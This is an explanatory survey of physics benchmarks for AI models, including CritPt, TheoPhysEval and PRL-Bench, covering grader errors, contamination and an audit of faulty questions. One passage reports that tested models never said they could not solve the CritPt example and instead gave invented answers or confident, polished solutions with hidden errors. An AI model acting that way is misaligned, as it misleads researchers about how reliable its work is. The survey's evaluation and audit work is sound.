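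Some small corrections affected grading. One changed a breakdown voltage from 9.2 to 9.1 kilovolts. The grader accepts numbers within 1% of the reference answer, so before the correction it would have marked the correct answer of 9.1 wrong.

The team also deleted 752 subquestions that asked for proofs, explanations or drawings, over a fifth of the total. PHYSICS therefore covers only the qualifying examination questions that have a definite answer. These still include some estimates, for which any answer of the right order of magnitude counts as correct.

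A problem counts as solved only if every answer in it is right, and the average problem has 2.47 answers. If mistakes were independent, GPT-6 Astra's score of 90.4% would mean it got about 96% of individual answers right. Electromagnetism is the hardest branch when each answer is marked separately. Quantum mechanics has the lowest share of solved problems, averaged over all 53 tested models, but largely because its problems ask for more answers.

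The leading models are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra's score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful computer, scored 88.5%. An earlier Qwen model of similar size scored 19.4%.

The revision probably inflates the top scores, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the agents that corrected the reference answers and then took the test. They get credit for any mistake they share with the corrected answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no part in the corrections and scored close to them, which suggests that this effect is small.

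The other feature is a final review of the problems that all five leading models had missed, which removed 75 with confirmed defects. Deleting faulty problems is reasonable, but reviewing only the ones these models missed can only raise their scores. If the 75 were spread evenly over the set, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 84% before the review. Equally faulty problems would have stayed in if any of the five models had given the answer marked correct.

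The grader, GLM-5.3-Flash, also marked its own replies and gave them 85.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the same replies 80.6%. Human reviewers mostly agreed with GLM-5.3-Flash when the two graders disagreed about another model's answers, but they did not check its marking of its own replies.

### A pendulum above a slab of glass

The Halley's comet problem in SciBench takes one law and two given numbers. A qualifying problem usually leaves more of the decisions to the solver:

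> A small bead of mass m and charge q hangs on an insulating thread of length l. At rest it is a height h above a thick, wide slab of glass with relative permittivity κ. Find the angular frequency of small swings.

The solver first needs a model of the glass. The bead's charge polarizes the surface, which pulls the bead down. Adding up the pull from every patch of surface is laborious, but the glass has the same effect on the bead as a single "image" charge of −q(κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at a depth h below the surface. The image moves sideways with the bead, so the pull is always vertical:

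$$F = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\,\frac{q^2}{16\pi\varepsilon_0 h^2}$$

Next comes an approximation. When the thread makes a small angle θ with the vertical, the bead is higher by about lθ²/2, and lifting it there takes energy (mg + F)lθ²/2. The pull weakens slightly as the bead rises, but that changes the energy only by terms in θ⁴, which are negligible for small swings. The bead then behaves like a pendulum with a little extra gravity:

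$$\omega^2 = \frac{g}{l} + \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\,\frac{q^2}{16\pi\varepsilon_0\, m\, l\, h^2}$$

The formula gives the expected result in two limiting cases. With κ = 1 there is effectively no slab, and it reduces to the formula for an ordinary pendulum. As κ grows without limit, the fraction tends to 1, as it should for a metal plate. Using the wrong sign for the image charge would imply that the glass slows the pendulum, which should look suspicious because a charged object attracts neutral matter.

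For a 1 g bead with a charge of 10 nanocoulombs, hanging from a 10 cm thread 1 cm above glass with κ = 5, the frequency is 10.6 radians per second. Treating the image charge as fixed gives 13.7, and ignoring the glass gives 9.9, which is 7% too low. If the charge were 8 nanocoulombs, ignoring the glass would give an answer within 5% of the correct one, and SciBench's rule would accept it. About 60% of the answers in PHYSICS are formulas, and its grader rejects a formula with a missing term even if the term changes the numerical result only slightly.

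### Competition problems

PHYBench tests a different kind of difficulty. Its rope question needs only the balance of forces, and the solution takes a few lines once the solver sees that the balls' centers form a regular tetrahedron. Three equal balls touch on a smooth table with a rope around them, and a fourth ball of weight P rests on top. The line from the top ball's center to each lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3), so supporting the top ball takes a force of P/√6 at each contact. The horizontal part of that force, P/(3√2), pushes each lower ball outward, and two stretches of rope 60° apart hold it in. The tension T therefore satisfies √3 T = P/(3√2), which gives T = P/(3√6), the answer the automatic grader rejected.

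PHYBench's questions range from secondary-school to olympiad level, so its overall score averages over problems of very different difficulty. Ansari and colleagues could use only 100 of the 500 questions because the reference answers to the other 400 are private.

PRISM-Physics sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. In one sample problem, a diver goes from a 10 m board into water, where the drag is proportional to the square of the speed. The solver must find the speed on impact (14 m/s), the speed as a function of depth, and the depth at which the speed has fallen to a tenth of its impact value (5.76 m). Each part builds on the previous one. Of the 1,401 problems, 549 require an image.

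The 2026 scores wrongly suggest that PRISM-Physics is far harder than doctoral qualifying problems and that a year of progress hardly helped on PHYBench. After experts excluded faulty questions and replaced the original graders, the same three models scored between 85% and 95% on the PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics samples.

PhysReason is closer to PhysElite in content. Its 1,200 problems all come from publicly archived contests and have worked solutions, and four in five include a diagram.

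### When the solutions are already public

Contamination is a bigger risk for these sets than for GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were new. Exercise books, old qualifying exams and olympiad papers circulate with full solutions, and students post them online.

*UGPhysics* tested for contamination by cutting a problem and its solution at random points and checking whether a model continued with exactly the same five tokens (words or pieces of words). The test flagged at most 0.75% of problems for any model, which is good evidence that the models of 2024 had not memorized the wording. But the test can't detect a model that learned the solution in other words. The English versions are new translations, so a model trained on the Chinese originals could pass. Zhao and colleagues state that the overlap between PHYSICS and models' training data has not been measured.

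The errors in the PHYSICS reference answers offer a partial check on whether models memorized the published solutions. The agents' answers differed from the reference answers in 245 problems, and independent derivations confirmed the agents' answers. A model that reproduced the published solutions from memory would repeat any errors in them, so this suggests that the agents calculated their answers. But some errors may have arisen when the undergraduates prepared the problems, and a model could have recalled the correct answers to those from the published solutions.

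*PhysElite* collects the everyday practice material of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students to reduce the overlap, but that material includes textbooks and past competition papers. Among its printed samples, a problem about water sloshing in a Swedish lake is from the 1984 International Physics Olympiad, and one about a glass prism in a laser beam is from the 1993 Olympiad.

Four leading models scored over 10 points higher on PhysElite's hardest problems than on its medium ones, whereas the students did steadily worse as the problems got harder. The PhysElite paper attributes the models' higher scores to companies training them on olympiad problems, which the hard group resembles most. Another possible explanation is that the difficulty labels are poor, since the annotators set some of them partly by the length of the solution.

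Newer problems reduce the risk that models saw them in training, but only for a while. HiPhO, another olympiad set, uses 13 exam papers from 2024 and 2025, which later models may well have seen.

### What PhysElite's 33.7% measures

Grok-4.2 scored highest of the 18 models on PhysElite, answering 33.7% of the problems correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and the human baseline was 48.5%. These model scores are the lowest in the table apart from those on PRISM-Physics, whose grader was at fault, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the physics.

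The figures may explain some of the low scores, since every problem has at least one, but o3-mini came third with 26.2% after receiving only the text. It beat GPT-5.2 (24.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (21.8%), which are about a year newer and saw the diagrams. Misread geometry accounted for only 8% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's errors. Another 31% were misreadings of the physical setup, some of which may also involve diagrams. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's olympiad questions, so its lower score than o3-mini here probably reflects something besides skill at olympiad physics, perhaps the settings under which each model ran.

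Three models judge each final answer, and a problem with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right. Grok-4.2 earned 47.6% when the judges scored its steps instead of its final answers. The judges' instructions allow a 5% error in numbers, which doesn't suit every problem. One problem is to estimate the distance between a camera and a lamp to within about 20%. The reference answer is 13 cm and the solution gives 10 to 17 cm as the acceptable range, but the 5% rule would reject 12 cm. The judges see the solution, though, so they may have been more lenient than their instructions.

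Some of the problems are unsuitable for any model. One sample problem, from a laboratory examination, requires the solver to build a spectrometer from a CD-ROM, measure how a light sensor responds to different colors and plot the results. The only number in the reference answer is the temperature of the lamp's filament, 2,940 K, which a solver without the apparatus can only guess.

In another sample, three equal masses slide inward along frictionless spiral tracks under their mutual gravity, from a distance 2r to a distance r from the center. At each distance they move as fast as they would in a straight fall, but the track is about nine times as long, so the trip takes about 30.9 √(r³/Gm). The printed solution gives a tenth of that. The benchmark classifies this problem as modern physics, although it needs only Newton's laws.

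PhysElite's developers checked 800 problems and found no errors in the solution steps. They looked for missing reasoning, inconsistent steps and missing formulas, so they could have missed answers that were wrong for other reasons. For the PHYSICS benchmark, agents solved every problem from scratch and changed about a quarter of the reference answers.

The models also had no tools, while the students had calculators. When Claude Opus 4.6 could run Python on a sample of 400 problems, its score rose by 15 points. The gain on the full set would probably be smaller, because the sample had a larger share of numerical problems.

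The human baseline of 48.5% overstates what one student would score, because two or three students attempted each problem and the makers kept the best result. If the students' successes were independent, each student would have solved about 28% of the problems with two students per problem, or about 20% with three. Students tend to find the same problems hard, so the true figure for one student is higher than these estimates, but it must be below 48.5%. Grok-4.2's 33.7% was not a best-of-several score, so it may be close to what a single prize-winning student would get.

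Even the headline number is uncertain by a couple of percentage points. Weighting Grok-4.2's scores in the five branches of physics by the number of problems in each gives 31.6%.

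## Which benchmarks test research-level physics?

Six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test models on research-level physics problems. Unlike qualifying exam problems, whose solutions examiners have checked for years, these have no published answer, and specialists may need hours or days to solve them.

| Benchmark | Source of problems | Size | Form of answer | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPBench | New problems by researchers | 57 | Checked by program or rubric | – |
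| CMT-Benchmark | New problems by researchers | 50 | Options, numbers, formulas, operators | 30% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| CritPt | New problems by researchers | 70, plus one example | Numbers, formulas, Python functions | 5.7% (GPT-5, 2025), 35.7% (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |
| PRL-Bench | Recent journal papers | 100 | Short answers, with rubrics | 44.3 points out of 100 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| TheoPhysEval | New problems by researchers | 50 | Numbers | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
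| FrontierPhysics | Physicists' own research | 56 | Structured results and a manuscript | 27% (2026) |

Scores on these benchmarks aren't comparable because PRL-Bench gives partial credit, TheoPhysEval and FrontierPhysics let models work for a long time with tools, and the CritPt scores come from models without tools.

### TPBench and CMT-Benchmark

Chung, Gao and colleagues published TPBench in February 2025. It has 57 problems in high-energy theory and cosmology. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes them as novel, written by researchers, and graded partly by program and partly by rubric. Some of the problems are simpler than research level, so the overall score doesn't measure research ability alone. Its influence has been mostly on later benchmarks, including CritPt, which uses some of its ideas about answer formats.

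CMT-Benchmark covers only condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles produce behavior such as magnetism and superconductivity. An international panel of postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote its 50 problems. Each had to write problems they would expect a strong graduate student in their group to solve.

The panel worked in a shared spreadsheet that could send a draft problem to GPT-4o and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and mark their answers. Writers used it to find ambiguities and make their problems harder. Once all four models had failed to solve a problem, another panel member checked the problem and its solution. This adversarial filtering disadvantages GPT-4o and the Google models in particular, since GPT-5 wasn't in the spreadsheet.

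An answer can be a choice from a list, a number, a formula or an expression made of quantum operators. Operators are hard to mark automatically because their order matters. For the operators that add and remove a photon, *aa*† equals *a*†*a* + 1, but a program that treated the symbols as ordinary numbers would mark *aa*† and *a*†*a* as equal. Pan and colleagues' program uses rules like this one to put all the operators in a standard order before comparing two expressions. It gives no partial credit.

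When the benchmark was released, GPT-5 solved 30% of the problems, with a standard error of about 6 points, and the average over 17 models was 11.4%. There were 18 problems that no model solved. The dataset is publicly available on Hugging Face, so later models may have trained on it.

At least one of the published sample answers looks wrong. Part of the problem is to count the lowest-energy states of an open chain of N magnetic spins, in which neighbors interact alternately through their x and y components. The reference answer is 2^(N/2−1), which gives one state for two spins. But two spins have a single interaction, and its energy is lowest when both point along +x or both along −x, so there are two states. The correct count for an open chain is 2^(N/2). The reference formula works for four spins in a closed ring, so the writer may have had a ring in mind. A model that solved the problem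 as printed would get no credit, and the second panel member who checked the answer missed the error.

Some answers are also easy to guess. One problem is to count the low-energy waves in each of two kinds of magnet on a triangular lattice, and the answer is "1;3". A solver who knows that such counts are usually between one and three has a fair chance of guessing it.

### How CritPt's problems were made

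Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out that kind of guess in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. More than 50 physicists from about 30 institutions wrote the problems from their own research, in a project led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. The main set has 70 challenges, plus one public example. Each challenge is modeled on a small warm-up project that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student, and is split into two to four smaller questions called checkpoints. The usual totals of 71 challenges and 190 checkpoints include the example. The team's 2026 abstract for the American Physical Society, which has the same title, gives 75 challenges and 200 checkpoints.

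Most challenges are of three types:

- a published result with the conditions changed
- a known method applied to a new system
- the intermediate steps that a paper left out

The answers are new, but the knowledge needed to reach them is public. The question writers avoided quantities that tend to come out as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details, and asked for long decimals, large whole numbers or complicated formulas. They grouped yes-or-no questions with related questions and required all the answers to be right.

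Each CritPt challenge took over 40 hours of specialist work, or more than 2,800 hours for the set. Coordinators sent most drafts back for revision at least three times, and the most complex up to ten times. Researchers in neighboring fields then reviewed each problem, and other physicists checked the algebra. The team used models' replies to find loopholes and unclear wording, but Zhu and colleagues say they avoided selecting problems based on whether a particular model failed them. In terms of problem selection, CritPt's low scores at release are therefore better evidence about the models than CMT-Benchmark's.

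### The error-detection challenge

The public example comes from quantum computing, where every operation on qubits, the units that store information, can introduce errors. In this challenge, a code spreads the information in two "logical" qubits over four physical ones. Two joint measurements on the four reveal some of the errors, and the experimenter discards any run in which an error shows up. A circuit with five two-qubit gates prepares a particular logical state, using a fifth qubit as an extra check. After each gate, with probability p, one of 15 equally likely errors hits the gate's two qubits. The task is to find the fidelity of the surviving runs (the probability that their logical state is the intended one) as an exact function of p.

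Each gate has 16 possible outcomes, including no error, so the circuit's five gates have 16^5, or about a million, combinations. The physicist who wrote the challenge says that solving it requires a program that follows each error through the circuit, but it can also be solved on paper.

Completely scrambling two qubits is the same as picking one of 16 outcomes at random, one of which is no error. A gate with error probability p therefore behaves exactly like a gate that scrambles its qubits with probability 16p/15 and otherwise works perfectly. Let λ = 1 − 16p/15 be the probability that a gate doesn't scramble its qubits.

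The perfect final state has 32 symmetries, counting the trivial one. Each is a combination of measurements whose result is always +1 if nothing has gone wrong. The experimenter can use eight of them to detect errors without disturbing the logical information. Tracing a combination backwards through the circuit shows which gates would randomize its result if they scrambled. If there are w such gates, the average result falls from 1 to λ^w.

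The share of runs that survive is the average over the eight usable combinations, and the share that survive in the right state is the average over all 32:

$$P_{\text{survive}} = \frac{1+\lambda^4+6\lambda^5}{8}, \qquad P_{\text{right}} = \frac{1+3\lambda^2+3\lambda^3+4\lambda^4+21\lambda^5}{32}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the fidelity:

$$F = 1 - \frac{3(1-\lambda^2)(1-\lambda^3)}{4(1+\lambda^4+6\lambda^5)}$$

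The reference answer, written in terms of p, is a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625. If each gate fails 1% of the time, about 95.6% of runs survive, and roughly one in 15,000 of the surviving runs is in the wrong state.

The problem of a pendulum above a slab of glass, typical of qualifying examinations, needs an image charge and a small-angle approximation, both of which are in standard textbooks. The error-detection challenge has no textbook formula to start from. The solver has to know the terminology of a research field, choose a method and count a great many cases exactly. Checking limits also helps less, because any answer of roughly the right form gives a fidelity of 1 when p is 0. An answer with a miscounted coefficient therefore passes that check but receives no credit.

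The first checkpoint uses a simpler circuit that joins the four qubits into two separate pairs. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair unchanged and 12 damage it, so the fidelity before any error detection is (1 − 12p/15)². GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini got this right on all five attempts. The third checkpoint repeats the challenge question. GPT-5 solved the challenge in four out of five attempts when it could run code, two out of five when it could also search the web, and none without tools. None of the other models solved it.

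The physicist noted that no model said it couldn't solve the problem. The weaker models gave a different invented answer each time, which a researcher would notice. When the stronger models made mistakes on the second checkpoint, they wrote well-organized solutions with small errors in the algebra or the assumptions, which the physicist considered more dangerous.

### Marking on a private server

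A model first solves the challenge in its own words, then copies its final answer into a short code template. Zhu and colleagues separated the two steps so that formatting wouldn't interfere with the reasoning. The grader then treats three kinds of answer differently:

- **Numbers** have to fall within a tolerance that the problem's writer chose. Exact results must agree to 12 significant digits.
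- **Formulas** go to SymPy, with extra routines for expressions that it can't simplify unaided. The compact formula for F and the polynomial version should therefore both count as correct.
- **Python functions** run on test inputs that the writer selected, including extreme cases.

If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right. Setting a tolerance for each problem clearly improves on SciBench's uniform 5%, though it depends on the writer's judgment and a correct reference answer.

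The solutions to the 70 challenges are private. Developers send their models' answers to an online server, which returns only the overall share that were correct. It accepts complete sets of 70 answers and allows ten submissions a day per account. A developer could still test a guess by changing one answer and checking whether the score changes, but they could test only a few guesses a day, and a wrong guess wouldn't reveal the right answer. The greater risk is that the questions are public, so a company could pay physicists to solve them.

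### CritPt's scores and its second version

In the current version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 5.7% without tools, and no other model scored above 2%. An earlier version reported 4.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 attempted each of the 70 challenges five times, so those scores correspond to 20 and 14 correct answers out of 350. Letting GPT-5 run code raised its score to 10.6%, and adding web search raised it to 12.6%.

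GPT-5 did better on the checkpoints, scoring 15.3% when it built on its own earlier answers and 20.0% when it received the correct ones. Zhu and colleagues count a challenge as consistently solved if at least four of the five attempts are right, and they describe a sharp drop in every model's score under this rule. The score of GPT-5 with code and search, however, fell only from 12.6% to 10.0%. Most of its score came from seven challenges that it solved nearly every time, and it failed almost all the others on every attempt.

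Scores on CritPt rose slowly at first, then much faster in 2026. The Decoder reported 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 second at 4.9%. GPT-5.2 then led with 11.6%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. In 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 32.3% under the original marking, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page now lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with 35.7%.

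The leading score of 35.7% came from the model's second-highest effort setting. The highest setting scored 35.4%, one fewer correct answer out of 350, so the difference is not meaningful. Artificial Analysis ran the 70 challenges without tools, so the 35.7% is comparable with GPT-5's 5.7%. The best score has risen about sixfold in little over a year.

These scores are for an old version of the benchmark. Its makers have released a corrected dataset, CritPt v2, which also has 70 challenges, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page lists the original as a legacy test. The testing conditions have also changed, and models can now run code in a sandbox without internet access. Code alone nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the original, so a higher score on v2 would not by itself show that a model had improved or that the corrections had mattered.

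Artificial Analysis includes a hard subset of 40 of the 70 v2 challenges in its index of overall model ability. Each model attempts each challenge five times, the official server marks the answers, and the result counts for 10% of the index. Scores on the subset should be lower than scores on the full set. For example, a model that solved all 30 other challenges and half of the hard ones would score 71% on v2 and 50% on the subset. With only 40 challenges, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as high as 8 points.

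### PRL-Bench

*PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 100 theoretical and computational papers published in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes work that needed large datasets, specialized software or heavy computing. More than ten specialists turned the papers into 100 tasks, each with a scientific motivation, a goal and several subtasks, but without the steps to the solution. Other specialists checked the tasks against the papers.

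The subtasks are mostly independent, so an early mistake usually doesn't affect later ones. Each has a reference answer, which can be a number, a formula or a judgment, and a rubric for the intermediate steps. GPT-5 grades the answer and the steps, and the points add up to a score out of 100.

The main protection against contamination is the papers' recent dates, and Miao and colleagues turned off web search during the tests. The dates offer limited protection because physicists usually post a paper online months before a journal publishes it, so a model could have trained on some of the results before their official publication date. The tasks are also public now, and the papers have been out for most of a year, so the newest models could have trained on them.

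Of the six models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 44.27 points, Qwen 3.5 Plus second with 40.05, and Kimi K2.5 last with 33.89. Models could run code, and the scores are averages over five attempts. Because of the partial credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have completed far fewer than 44 of the tasks.

Miao and colleagues found that the most common error for most models was choosing the wrong physical model or formula, which accounted for 47% of GPT-5.4's errors and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They conclude that the models lack knowledge of advanced theoretical physics, but this category also covers cases where a model knows the right formula and fails to see that it applies. In contrast, 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers. It often restarted its derivations and introduced assumptions to patch them, which looks more like trouble managing a long task than a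 lack of physics knowledge.

### TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on research-level physics. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day without AI, and someone in a neighboring specialty much longer. Most contributors changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem, for example, is to redo in four dimensions a published calculation for a five-dimensional black hole. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they diverge. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper but used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

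Every answer is numerical. If the natural answer was a formula, the organizers supplied values to put into it, which avoids having to compare expressions. One such question is about the rate at which axions (hypothetical light particles) turn into photons in a solid. The organizers supplied two axion masses, 25 eV and 15 eV, and specified that the solid absorbs energy only in units of 16.6 eV. The lighter axion doesn't have enough energy, so its rate should be zero, and a solver who applies the formula mechanically could miss that.

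The models ran inside agent programs that let them write and run code, with up to eight hours for most problems.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 per problem. Each model made one attempt, so small gaps between scores are unreliable. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Claude Opus 5.5 did and three more, but if the two were equally good, one of them would solve all three problems on which they differed a quarter of the time by chance. Web search barely changed the scores, even though many problems rely on formulas from specialized papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the literature. Their inference is hard to reconcile with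 what Miao and colleagues concluded from older models.

At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the organizers checked with the experts, they found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions and that the model had been right every time. Rechecking only the disputed answers can only raise a model's score, as it did in the final review of the PHYSICS set. The effect is probably small here, because an expert and a model that both made mistakes would rarely reach the same long decimal. But some contributors used AI tools to solve their problems, and a shared error is more likely in those cases.

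No model solved the one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed. The solver is given a curve and has to find the differential equation that produced it. The organizers concede that the solution involves some play on the problem's wording.

Chandra and colleagues judged by inspection that their problems are more advanced on average than CritPt's, yet the best score is 98% on their benchmark and 35.7% on CritPt. Tools and time probably explain much of the gap, since the CritPt figure comes from models that couldn't run code. Faulty questions and marking may explain some of the rest, as they did on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. The choice of problems also matters. TheoPhysEval's organizers kept problems that models could solve and left out important open questions, which they encouraged contributors to publish instead.

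The problems are now public, so scores from future models will be harder to trust. The problems also start at a late stage of research, after someone has turned a vague question into a specific calculation. Chandra and colleagues report from their own experience that models are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier version when the original is too hard.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests more of the research process. Its 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists, and an agent has to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a manuscript. To pass, it must satisfy automatic tests and the essential items of a rubric. None of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed more than 46 of 168 runs (27%). A manual review attributed most failures to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and fewer to gaps in physics knowledge or execution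 errors.

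## Do low physics scores reflect the models or the benchmarks?

In 2026, scores on physics benchmarks do not fall steadily as the problems get harder. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the research problems in TheoPhysEval, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 13% on PRISM-Physics, a set of exercises and examination questions. An audit published in September 2026 by Ansari and colleagues, a team led by physicists at Yale University, explains much of this. They concluded that six well-known benchmarks badly understate how well leading models solve well-posed problems, though some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

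### What the reviewers checked

The six sets are UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, CMT-Benchmark, CritPt and the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team left out every question with an image. Reviewers took questions in their own subfields and attributed each error to the model, the grader or the benchmark.

For four of the sets, reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, meaning that the original grader had rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question in PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers checked questions whether or not the model had failed them. They checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because the team lacked specialists for the other 14.

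| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
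| **Total** | | **194** | **95** | **19** |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were model errors. The 6% is the model's share of the errors, not how often it gets physics wrong. The counting method also lowers this share. A faulty question counts as a benchmark error even if the model's answer was wrong too, and the 51 benchmark errors in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt may include questions the model answered acceptably.

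Nearly all the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where a program alone marks the answers. Of the 130 answers marked wrong on these two benchmarks, 88 were correct. UGPhysics, which uses a language model as a second check, had three grader errors among its 22 failures.

### A rejected answer and an incomplete question

On PHYBench's rope question, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball, and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

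$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{18}$$

The program gave this answer 0 out of 100, so it either couldn't read the answer or counted differences amounting to at least 60% of the reference formula. Extra attempts didn't help because the program rejected all five.

The PRISM-Physics grader made a similar mistake on the problem about a diver. The model's answer matched the reference in all four parts and differed only in notation, such as writing "≈ 5.76 m" instead of "= 5.76 m".

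CritPt's challenge 44 has a different fault. It asks for an energy without giving the formula that defines it. The question concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which magnetic spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and each interacts with one neighbor through its x component, one through y and one through z. It sets all three interaction strengths to 1, specifies a small lattice, and asks how many lowest-energy states there are, how many of them are of a type called flux-free, and what their energy is to three decimal places.

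Physicists commonly write that formula in two ways. One uses Pauli matrices σ, whose measured values are +1 and −1. The other uses spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are +1/2 and −1/2. Each term in the energy multiplies two of them:

$$S_i S_j = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j$$

The lowest energy of a single pair is therefore −1 in the first convention and −1/4 in the second, and the energy of the whole lattice changes by the same factor of four. The two counts stay the same, but CritPt gives no partial credit, so a solver who picks the other convention scores zero.

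The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the energy with Pauli matrices and an explicit sign. Alexei Kitaev's original paper also uses Pauli matrices, so a specialist might have guessed the convention. Calling the question faulty is reasonable, but it is a matter of judgment.

Other faults are indisputable. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between pairs of stars. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The algebra in the worked solution was correct, but the last line contained an arithmetic error and should have given 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance, a speed or any timing data.

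### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues then retested the models on corrected versions of all six sets. They dropped the faulty questions from the first four sets and repaired those they could in the other two, fixing 29 of 30 in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of 21 in CritPt. A language model graded the answers, following instructions adapted from Humanity's Last Exam.

The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts per question, except for the original CritPt score, which comes from Artificial Analysis and averages five attempts. The last column is calculated from the published figures and is deliberately harsh, counting every question missing from the corrected set as wrong.

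| Benchmark | Questions before | Score before | Questions kept | Score after | Missing questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 26.5% | 87 | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 13.0% | 74 | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 83.0% | 82 | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% | 45.2% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% | 85.5% |
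| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% | 67.5% |

The other two leading models also improved on every set. Claude Fable 5's corrected scores range from 76% to 88%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 55% to 91%.

### Gains from better marking and gains from dropped questions

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the corrected marking accepted far more answers. The original PRISM-Physics grader accepted 52 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 400 answers, and the corrected one accepted 280 of 296. On PHYBench, the number accepted rose from 106 to 314. These gains are convincing because they hold up under the harsh calculation and mostly depend on whether two expressions are equal, which is easy to check.

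The rise on Humanity's Last Exam has a different cause. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% (382 accepted answers in 808 attempts) to 79% (365 in 464) only because the correction removed 86 questions. UGPhysics shows the same pattern, with accepted answers falling from 332 to 302.

GPT-5.6-Sol had already answered 104 of the 116 remaining Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly at least once in the run that selected questions for review, so its corrected score was almost certain to be high. Whether that score is fair depends on whether the 86 dropped questions really were faulty. If they were, at least 43% of the text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had a defect. That is well above the 18% to 30% of chemistry and biology answers that specialists have disputed, although the physics reviewers also counted missing assumptions as defects.

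Two reviewers independently labelled 84 of the 98 failed questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of those, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. If all 13 had stayed in the set and the model had failed every attempt at them, its score would still be about 71%. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers could lower the corrected score by several points, but not back to 47%.

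A bias shared by the reviewers would be harder to detect. The reviewers of these four sets were doctoral students who could see the model's answer and an AI-generated preliminary review. Reading a confident argument against the reference answer makes a reviewer more likely to reject that answer. The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was safer in this respect because reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

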